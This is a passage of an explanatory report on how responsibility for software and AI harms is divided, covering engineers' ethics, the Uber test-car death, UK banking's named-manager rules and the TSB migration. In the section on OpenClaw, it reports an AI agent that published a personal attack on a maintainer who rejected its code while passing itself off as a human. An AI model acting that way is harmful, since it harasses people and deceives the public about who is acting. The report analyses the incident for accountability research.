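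Participants joined the study because they had concerns, so it can't show how common such concerns are. A separate 2024 survey of 421 developers suggests they are not rare. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company.

In the interviews, the result depended heavily on how much of the company's business the engineer was questioning.

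| What the engineer questioned | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes | An investigation found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was helping government surveillance | It was already in use, so he felt powerless and put in less effort |
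| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in asking the founders to close their company |

Concerns about bugs are the most likely to be addressed because companies usually want their products to work. But even a modest fix could be rejected. One engineer's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever workers left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work.

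Some engineers succeeded by giving a reason other than ethics. A researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop facial identification, which works out who is in a picture. He told them that the team only had enough staff for the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. Like the garment team's delay, this may have prevented harm without making anyone answer the ethical question.

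Refusing outright could work too. A hospital software developer told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not rush out an update that might endanger patients. Management reconsidered. Resigning was less reliable. One engineer's company hired a replacement, while another engineer heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to take these risks. Engineers on American work visas had less freedom, because losing a job could force them to leave the country if they did not quickly find another.

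### Who feels free to criticise

Most objections begin with a remark in a meeting, and some people feel much safer than others making one. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied 16 people in four teams that already discussed AI ethics together. Three of the teams worked at two companies, and the fourth was an activist group. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with technologies such as autonomous food delivery. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from their usual discussions.

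The company teams mostly discussed harms that they could fix with a technical change to their product. They treated other concerns, even valid ones, as out of scope and did not expect to act on them. When someone raised the climate effects of large language models, colleagues replied that they had been told to use the models. One researcher said that ethics was not his job because a specialist committee and a member of his team handled it. Critics of separate ethics teams fear this effect, and others in the study saw the same division of labour as a serious problem.

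Status also affected who spoke. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether the mistake was hers. Another had heard that she was too negative and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most. Several participants were more careful when managers were present, but members of a team that played with its manager said they could speak freely.

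The sample is small, and many teams refused to take part because their work was sensitive. Those that agreed may be more open than most, so the study could understate how reluctant people are to criticise. That reluctance affects accountability because managers can't respond to concerns that junior colleagues don't raise.

### An experiment with uncommitted staff

Studies of responsible AI tend to attract people who already care about it, and Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach those who don't. At the organisation where they had watched project teams ignore harm-assessment templates, a data scientist they asked about possible concerns immediately said the project had none. They suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender had led engineers to think responsible AI was irrelevant to other kinds of product. They wondered whether stories about the engineers' own systems would work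 better.

The researchers advertised the experiment as a study of how people evaluate machine learning, without emphasising ethics. They classed five of the 29 participants with usable results as committed advocates of responsible AI. The others included two who dismissed it as hype or irrelevant and nine who knew little about it but were mostly willing to learn.

Each participant used parts of Microsoft's assessment guide to look for possible harms in their own project twice, first without help and then with stories about harm. The researchers randomly gave them either ordinary AI-written stories or "sticky" ones, which an AI system had revised to be more concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, maintenance software delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

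| Stories in the second task | Average minutes without stories | Average minutes with stories | New categories of harm in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.4 |

One participant, who worked on tools that generate code, thought societal harms in that area were very low. They spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, they accepted that a model could serve people badly if their code was not in English, and said they had not known this counted as responsible AI.

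Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or setting stricter labelling standards. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a concrete change. Nine replies are weak evidence, especially as people who had changed their work may have been more likely to answer.

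The difference between the groups during the experiment is better evidence that the sticky stories made people think harder. But a researcher was present, and people may pay less attention at work when a deadline is close. The experiment also measured only whether engineers noticed harms, not whether they could get them fixed. The engineer who wanted to limit location tracking had already noticed the harm and found a solution, but he needed a manager who would give him time to build it.

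### Commitment without a mandate

Even people who join a project to prevent harm may see responsibility for harm as someone else's. In their University of Bath study of AI used against human trafficking, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed a developer who thought ethics belonged to the "applicator" of a technology, because its creator cannot know how people will use it. A participant who combined personal data to find traffickers said that, after several rounds of checks, the courts would decide. Do-Ngoc and Carmel object that developers' early choices about data and categories limit what later users can know and do.

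Other participants wanted to do more but lacked the means. One was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and wanted to spend time with the people who would use it. Their fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, and the participant lost motivation. By contrast, a researcher at an international organisation who also cared about the people affected had institutional backing, and could refuse to share victims' data with law enforcement because their unit's official purpose was protection.

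Do-Ngoc and Carmel use such cases to distinguish four points at which a concern can go unaddressed. People may not notice it, may decide that something else matters more, may lack the authority to act, or may build a safeguard that does not last. Training and stories mainly help people notice concerns, which helps explain their limits.

### Professional duty and the power to act

Defenders of individual responsibility can point to a long tradition. According to Vallor and Narayanan's *An Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics*, American engineering societies adopted their first ethical codes between 1912 and 1914, and professional engineers must meet ethical standards as a condition of membership. Software engineers also have a code, and *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) quotes a clause that gives them a duty to promote an ethical approach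 to the profession.

Engineers also make real choices. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) gives the example of a team asked to keep birds off a property. The team can weigh the ethical merits of several methods before it builds anything. Skilled engineers may also have bargaining power. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) argues that tech workers are powerful because they are scarce and valuable. One engineer in *It's about power* recalled that even during the 2008 financial crisis, every developer he knew could find a new job within a week or two, and he thought this gave them a duty to be stubborn about ethics. The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 weaken that argument, and it never applied equally to people on work visas.

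The objection is that giving people a duty without authority sets them up to take the blame. *Power and Play* notes that medicine has professional norms and legal accountability that AI companies lack. A software engineer who ignores the code of ethics usually faces no equivalent of a doctor's disciplinary tribunal, and one who follows it may lose their job. A company can then use professional duty to blame an engineer, while the public still has no one to question.

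A fair division of responsibility depends on what each person could have done. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that each organisation in an AI supply chain answer according to its contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The same rule works reasonably well for employees. The data scientist at the résumé company should answer for using past hires as the goal and for reporting what the tests showed. The product manager should answer for keeping the launch date. It would be unfair to blame the data scientist for the launch, but they should still have to explain the goal even though someone else approved the release.

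The rule also raises a question about engineers who mainly review AI-written code, because they may know less about it than if they had written it themselves. None of these studies examined whether such engineers feel more or less responsible for the result. Do-Ngoc and Carmel come closest, in a remark on human oversight in general. They cite Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that putting a person at the end of an automated process does not ensure effective oversight if that person lacks the knowledge, mental capacity or practical control to challenge the AI's decisions. If this holds for programming, and an engineer approves thousands of lines of code without time to understand them, the manager who set the pace should also have to answer for any failure.

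## How blame passes to reviewers, customers and AI systems

A person who supervises an automated system may get most of the blame when it fails, even if other people decided how the system worked and how much time the supervisor had to react. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and, with it, the people who designed and manage it.

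Blaming the operator is the reverse of the excuse Nissenbaum described, in which people blame the computer. Both excuses can help a company because they leave out its executives.

### How operators come to take the blame

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A reactor partly melted down after its operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators had inferred it, wrongly, from another reading. The plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but still wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

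The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how this pattern relates to compliance. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish points out that under American certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame. The standard tests the software alone, even though the accident arose from how the software and the pilots worked together.

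Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when reporters need an explanation before investigators have one.

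Her evidence is a handful of accidents and the news coverage of them. She studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She wrote about a fatal crash involving an Uber test car before prosecutors had charged anyone, but the official record now shows who was held accountable.

### Uber's fatal test crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving.

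The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates accidents but does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the car's behaviour to a fraction of a second.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

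Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. The operator got no warning during the pause. After it, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars could interfere with each other, but Uber made them work together within nine months of the crash. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result.

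With all these design choices, Uber relied on the operator to notice what the software missed. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers. Uber therefore knew about a hazard that its software did not account for, and left the operator to deal with it.

Uber had also made that person's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to a single operator so that it could run more cars. It said a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival affiliated with General Motors, used two people in each car. A second person would probably have noticed the operator watching the television show, and the NTSB found that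 the change had removed a safeguard.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. A camera filmed each operator, but managers seldom checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

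In effect, Uber treated the phone use as a series of individual lapses. But people who monitor a fairly reliable automated system tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or designed against it. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the Tempe operator's footage. In the last quarter of 2017, she had received a reward for good performance.

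### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB still named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between the operator and the company. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney announced that she had found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. She had taken over the case because Maricopa County's prosecutors had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. She did not explain her decision, which came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving unit, and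 the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

| Who | To whom they answered | For what | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Police, a grand jury and a criminal court | Failing to watch the road | A conviction and three years of supervised probation |
| Uber | The NTSB, Arizona's governor and Herzberg's family | Software design, staffing, supervision and safety culture | A suspension from testing in Arizona, a private settlement and a safety recommendation, but no criminal charge |
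| Uber's managers and engineers | Their employer, and the NTSB as witnesses | No public finding on any individual's decisions | No criminal charge |
| Arizona's transport department | The NTSB | Insufficient oversight of testing | Recommendations to the state, which it could ignore |

The operator faced the narrowest questions and the heaviest formal penalty of any individual. The NTSB asked much broader questions, but it can only recommend changes, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It resembles the ombudsman in Bovens's account, whose findings matter if someone with more power acts on them. Uber acted on many of the problems. It put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second pause and created a safety department. According to Uber's own simulation, its revised software would have prevented the crash. When the NTSB published its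 report, Arizona still had no process for approving tests.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. She describes operators with limited control, but this operator broke a rule she knew about, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. It was fair to hold her responsible for that. But no court examined the decisions to remove the second operator or delay the brakes, and the public never learned who made them. The prosecutor may have had good legal reasons for not charging Uber, since its tests were lawful and it is much harder to prove that a staffing decision was a crime than that a driver was not watching the road.

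Because an operator was in the car, Uber also didn't have to declare in writing that its cars met federal safety standards and could bring themselves to a safe stop. An order that Arizona's governor signed 17 days before the crash required that declaration only from companies testing empty cars. The state had no process for checking the declarations, so one from Uber might have changed little, but someone at the company would have had to make it.

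### When a person's teammate is an AI system

People had good reason to blame Uber's operator. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people assign responsibility when they have no such reason. In four experiments, 1,801 online participants read about a two-member bank team that handled loan applications and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number placed more of it on the person in question.

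| Mistake | Whom participants judged | Average with an AI teammate | Average with a human teammate | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (experiment 1) | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information (experiment 2) | An employee | 65–66 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers (experiment 2) | An employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients could not repay (experiment 3) | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
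| Discrimination (experiment 4) | Another person | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination (experiment 4) | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table includes a range because the paper gives two slightly different averages for one group. In every comparison, people put more responsibility on a person whose teammate was an AI system. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. In the first experiment, however, the average was below 50, so participants with an AI teammate put slightly more of the responsibility on the AI than on themselves.

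The researchers think people see an AI system as less free to choose what it does, so they expect the human to question or overrule it. In the second experiment, differences in perceived freedom statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point gap between the two kinds of team. Participants rated freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. The effect was not explained by how much of a mind people saw in the AI or by feeling that AI threatened their worth at work.

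Participants could divide responsibility only between the two teammates. They could not assign any to the manager who designed the process, the firm that sold the model or the bank's executives, so the experiments cannot show that blame moves away from leaders. But a company that calls an AI system an employee's "teammate" encourages people to consider only the employee and the system. All four experiments used imagined bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister them. The earlier studies they review found that people readily blame an AI system when they judge it on its own.

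Nyilasy and colleagues see a possible benefit, because at least someone accepts responsibility, but they warn that employees may take the blame for faults in the model. They advise companies to make clear who can override the AI and to record its recommendations. Both steps would help a recruiter who used the résumé ranker. Without a record of what the ranker showed on its first screen, people could easily conclude that the recruiter had overlooked the applicants with career gaps.

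### Passing ethical decisions to customers

A company that sells AI tools can also pass responsibility to the businesses that buy them. *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics* (Chi, Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) analysed 46 public documents from Google, Microsoft and Salesforce that mentioned diversity, inclusion or related rights. The documents included statements of principle, blog posts, training courses and product guides.

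The companies presented themselves as experts. They explained how to collect varied data, measure fairness and test a product on different kinds of users, but they usually left customers to decide which groups needed protection and from what. Their guides used terms such as "sensitive features", which customers could define for themselves. A Google document described a debate over which measure of fairness was fairest and concluded that there was no right answer. Chi and colleagues call these companies "ethics allocators" because they claim expertise but assign responsibility to someone else.

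Involving customers makes sense because a hospital and a lender may use the same tool, and each knows more than the developer does about the people it serves. In the documents, companies sometimes also asked customers to look beyond the law. Microsoft avoided the legal term "protected attributes" so that engineers would consider a wider range of groups, and Salesforce warned that a lawful bias might still be unethical. A customer who followed this advice would ask more questions than a compliance check requires, and would also have to answer them.

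That is a problem when the developer knows something the customer does not. An employer that buys the résumé ranker and has to choose which features to treat as sensitive will probably think of sex, race and age, but is unlikely to think of career gaps, which only the developer has seen in testing. Chi and colleagues also note that, under human rights standards, a business should address harms directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them.

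The study covers only what three companies said in public by 2021, not their contracts or private work with customers, where they may have accepted more or less responsibility. Legal liability depends on contracts and on the laws that limit or preserve developers' liability, so a product guide can't establish who is liable. The documents are better evidence of what the companies wanted customers to believe about each side's duties.

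### When only the AI is visible

Outsiders cannot even identify the customer behind some AI agents. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out long tasks by itself, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library. After one of the library's maintainers rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its blog and social media accounts made it look like a human programmer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

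Nguyen and colleagues use this incident to illustrate their argument that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave nobody able to answer for what happens, however hard people try. They analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and identified 20 conditions that contribute to this. Each condition has a diagnostic question, such as whether anyone can trace a harm to a specific decision, or whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

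The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, using the project's documentation, the maintainer's account and a security analysis. For example, hundreds of people had contributed to the software, its licence disclaimed liability, and the agent could act faster than anyone could supervise it. They found no evidence of the other three, which were people deferring uncritically to the AI, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

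The total of 17 conditions makes the case look stronger than it is. Some of them apply to every AI system, because none is a legal person or a human being, and the researchers hold that none can experience punishment. The agent therefore could not be held accountable for the attack, but somebody had set it running. If OpenClaw had required operators to register, the maintainer could have found that person. The researchers also chose an unusually autonomous system, which they acknowledge may have raised the count.

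Their argument is more moderate than its title suggests. They place the conditions on a continuum according to how hard they are to fix. A company can fix some with existing measures, such as making clear which employee is responsible for what. Others would require new laws or different commercial incentives. Only a few cannot be fixed, and even then a law could make a human liable regardless of fault or ban the system from certain uses.

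### Design, framing and the UK regulator's position

Nguyen and colleagues list beliefs and business incentives, as well as technical properties, among the conditions that make accountability impossible, and they argue that solving the technical problems would still leave a gap. Their findings therefore do not support the idea that a system's design matters more than whether its makers treat ethics as compliance or individual responsibility. OpenClaw's developers made a legal choice to disclaim liability, and they could have chosen differently without changing how the agent worked.

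The interviews also suggest that some practitioners pay too little attention to compliance. Twenty passages described people who did not know about the relevant standards or did not apply them, a problem that none of the 15 papers raised. These passages show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Investigators of the Uber crash had almost all the information that was missing in the OpenClaw case. The car had recorded its own decisions, cameras had filmed the operator, and everyone knew which company owned the car. These records allowed the NTSB to explain how the design had failed, but they did not lead the people who had chosen the design to explain their choice publicly.

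With Volvo's braking system switched on, Herzberg might well have survived, but Uber's managers would have been no more answerable. An Arizona rule requiring an executive to sign a plan for managing the risk of distracted operators might not have prevented the software failure, but it would have given prosecutors a named person to question. Design matters more for preventing harm and tracing it afterwards, while the framing of AI ethics, and the law behind it, has more influence on who must then explain the harm.

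Regulators can also reject a system's autonomy as an excuse. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, said in a report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for complying with that law when they develop or deploy AI agents or build them into their own systems. A British employer whose AI hiring agent misused applicants' data could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. The most serious breaches can lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

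This position removes one way to avoid blame, but only for harms that involve personal data, and only if the regulator can find out who was running the agent. It also makes the organisation responsible without specifying who inside it is accountable. The organisation could pay the fine while the executive who chose the agent, and decided how little supervision it needed, never has to explain either decision.

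## Rules that make named leaders answerable

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required British banks to tell financial regulators in advance which executive is responsible for which part of the business, so regulators can look up whom to question. This is a named-person rule, which makes an identified manager answerable for a defined area. It is the strongest counterexample to the critics' claim that compliance and individual responsibility narrow accountability, because it applies both to senior executives.

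Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis and the Libor scandal, in which traders rigged a benchmark interest rate. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that top bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. Two regulators enforce the rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The regime now covers most financial firms in the UK.

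### How the regime reaches an executive

A bank needs the regulators' approval before it can appoint a chief executive, chief risk officer or other senior manager. According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, it must submit a statement of responsibilities setting out the areas the person will manage. The bank also keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. The regulators can spot a gap before anything goes wrong, so executives will find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody was in charge.

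If the bank later breaks a rule, the statement tells the regulators whom to investigate. Simmons & Simmons' *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* sets out the legal test, which has applied since May 2016. The regulators can act against a senior manager if:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activities in which the breach occurred; and
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

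Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the regulator has to prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they did, but it dropped the idea before the duty took effect. The standard is what a reasonable manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done, so a manager's sincere belief that all was well isn't enough.

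Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, including one to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business meets the regulators' requirements. Penalties include public censure, fines and bans from the industry. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail can be jailed for up to seven years under a separate criminal offence.

The duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has broken a requirement, so it covers no more ethical questions than the underlying rules do. Some of those rules are broad. Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Suppose a bank assessed borrowers with a model like the résumé ranker, and the model marked down people who had changed careers. Discrimination law might not protect them, but the FCA could still ask the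 responsible executive whether the bank had considered the harm.

### TSB's failed computer migration

In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that did not work properly. The case did not involve AI, but it shows what "reasonable steps" means for an executive whose company depends on a technology supplier, as many companies that use AI do.

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the computer systems of Lloyds, its former owner. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a Sabadell platform. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to build and run a British version, and SABIS relied on other suppliers for parts of it. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm.

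The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) records that Abarca had agreed to answer for designing and managing the migration, as set out in his statement of responsibilities. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

Abarca was instrumental in TSB's decision to postpone the switchover planned for November 2017. The new schedule soon slipped too. Some services went live early and ran into problems, but TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could cope. On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished and one of four critical suppliers had not yet sent its written confirmation. Nearly all the assurances came with caveats about outstanding work. On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that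 SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied with its confirmation, but the board's papers did not include the letter.

TSB switched over that weekend. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. The PRA put the number of affected customers at 1.9 million and said the disruption took until December to resolve. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

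Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) records that the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million in December 2022. Four months later, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for breaking the conduct rule on reasonable steps. The PRA started with 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and took off 30 per cent because he settled early, so he paid roughly a tenth of a year's income. It did not find that he had acted recklessly or dishonestly.

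Many of the judges in Edelman's study accepted an employer's procedures without asking whether they were any good, but the PRA did ask. It found that SABIS's letter was partly a statement of "good intention or expectations" and that Abarca should have investigated further. He also could not rely on the fact that the suppliers' contracts met the outsourcing rules. The head of product at the résumé company would make a similar mistake by telling the board that the ranker was fair because the maker of its general-purpose model had said so.

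### Scapegoating and defensive paperwork

Neither regulator announced a penalty for TSB's chief executive or chair. Yet a 2019 review that TSB's board commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May criticised the board for not asking harder questions about the timetable. This gives some support to the objection that a named-person rule provides a scapegoat. Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him easy to pursue, whereas a board's collective decision is hard to attribute to one director.

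Abarca was still very different from the Uber test operator. He had helped to postpone the migration once, he had the seniority to demand better evidence, and the PRA punished him for accepting weak assurances himself. The regime also makes it difficult for a bank to shift the blame to someone junior. The function Abarca held belongs to the most senior executive responsible for an area, and the regulators must approve whoever takes it. An AI company that wrote its own named-person policy could instead name its head of responsible AI, who may have no power over a launch.

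Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that it was unclear whether a senior manager could also be liable for the failings of people below them. If regulators pursue only managers' own documented mistakes, penalties will tend to fall on the executive closest to the failure. But in 2018, the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Safety researchers at AI companies would benefit from a rule that held their chief executives accountable in the same way.

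A reasonable-steps test also encourages managers to document everything in case they need a defence. Some of these records can show who made a decision, such as Uber's removal of the second operator from its test cars, but others exist mainly to protect whoever wrote them. Abarca's signed assurance became part of the case against him instead of protecting him. His case should discourage empty paperwork, as long as regulators read the documents as closely as the PRA did.

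The British government thinks it can reduce the regime's burden on firms. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says the planned reforms will let firms manage risks more proportionately while keeping strong standards of accountability. Fewer forms need not weaken the regime, as long as the statements of responsibilities still leave no gaps.

### Evaluations and enforcement

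Official evaluations have been favourable. The FCA's 2019 review of banks found that most were taking the regime seriously, but firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. About 95 per cent of the firms surveyed for the PRA's 2020 evaluation said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

That figure is weak evidence, because the firms were answering a regulator that could punish them. All banks also joined the regime on the same day, so there was no similar group outside it for comparison. The evaluations show that senior managers noticed the rules and changed some procedures, but they can't show how many scandals the rules prevented.

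Enforcement has been rare. Macfarlanes reported that on 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime. The firm expected more fines within one to two years, but few followed. Critics see this as proof that the threat is empty. Defenders could reply that fines are rare because executives fear them and behave better, but timid regulators would also produce few fines.

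In Bovens's sense, an investigation can hold a manager accountable even if it ends without a fine. But customers and other managers usually don't hear about such an investigation, so they can't judge whether the regulator asked good questions or accepted poor answers.

### Senior managers and AI

The regime already applies to banks' use of AI, although it does not mention the technology. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records FCA officials telling MPs in October 2025 that individuals at financial firms would have to answer for harm AI caused to consumers. In January 2026, the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expected from senior managers. The FCA's reply pointed to guidance it had published in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

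In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes these examples as help with applying existing rules. A month later, the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers still have their regulatory obligations when using AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

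In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle says the October paper gives little detail about what the regulator expects. The complaint is reasonable, since a manager may have to defend a system whose decisions nobody can fully explain. But the TSB case already provides some guidance. A manager should find out what the supplier has tested, follow up on problems from earlier trials and show the board the evidence as well as the conclusion.

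The regime covers companies that develop AI only if they are also financial firms. If a bank's lending model fails, the bank's executive may have to answer to the FCA, but the executives of the company that trained the model do not. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to bring critical suppliers to the financial sector under regulators' supervision, but this makes the supplier answerable without giving its executives statements of responsibilities. A rule that holds named people responsible only at the developers' customers could make it easier for developers to act as what Chi and colleagues called "ethics allocators".

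### Signing the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

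The first trial of a chief executive on such charges showed how hard they are to prove. Prosecutors accused Richard Scrushy of leading a $2.7 billion accounting fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. His signature showed that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false. Five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

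Executives can also pass responsibility down to their managers. Many companies ask divisional managers to sign "sub-certifications" for their own figures before the chief executive signs the whole report. This may reveal problems early, or it may mainly give the chief executive someone to blame.

Research on the act's effects is mixed. Before it passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their companies' accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that investors reacted little to whether executives had certified on time. Investors may already have known which companies were unreliable, so the finding does not prove that certification had no effect on executives.

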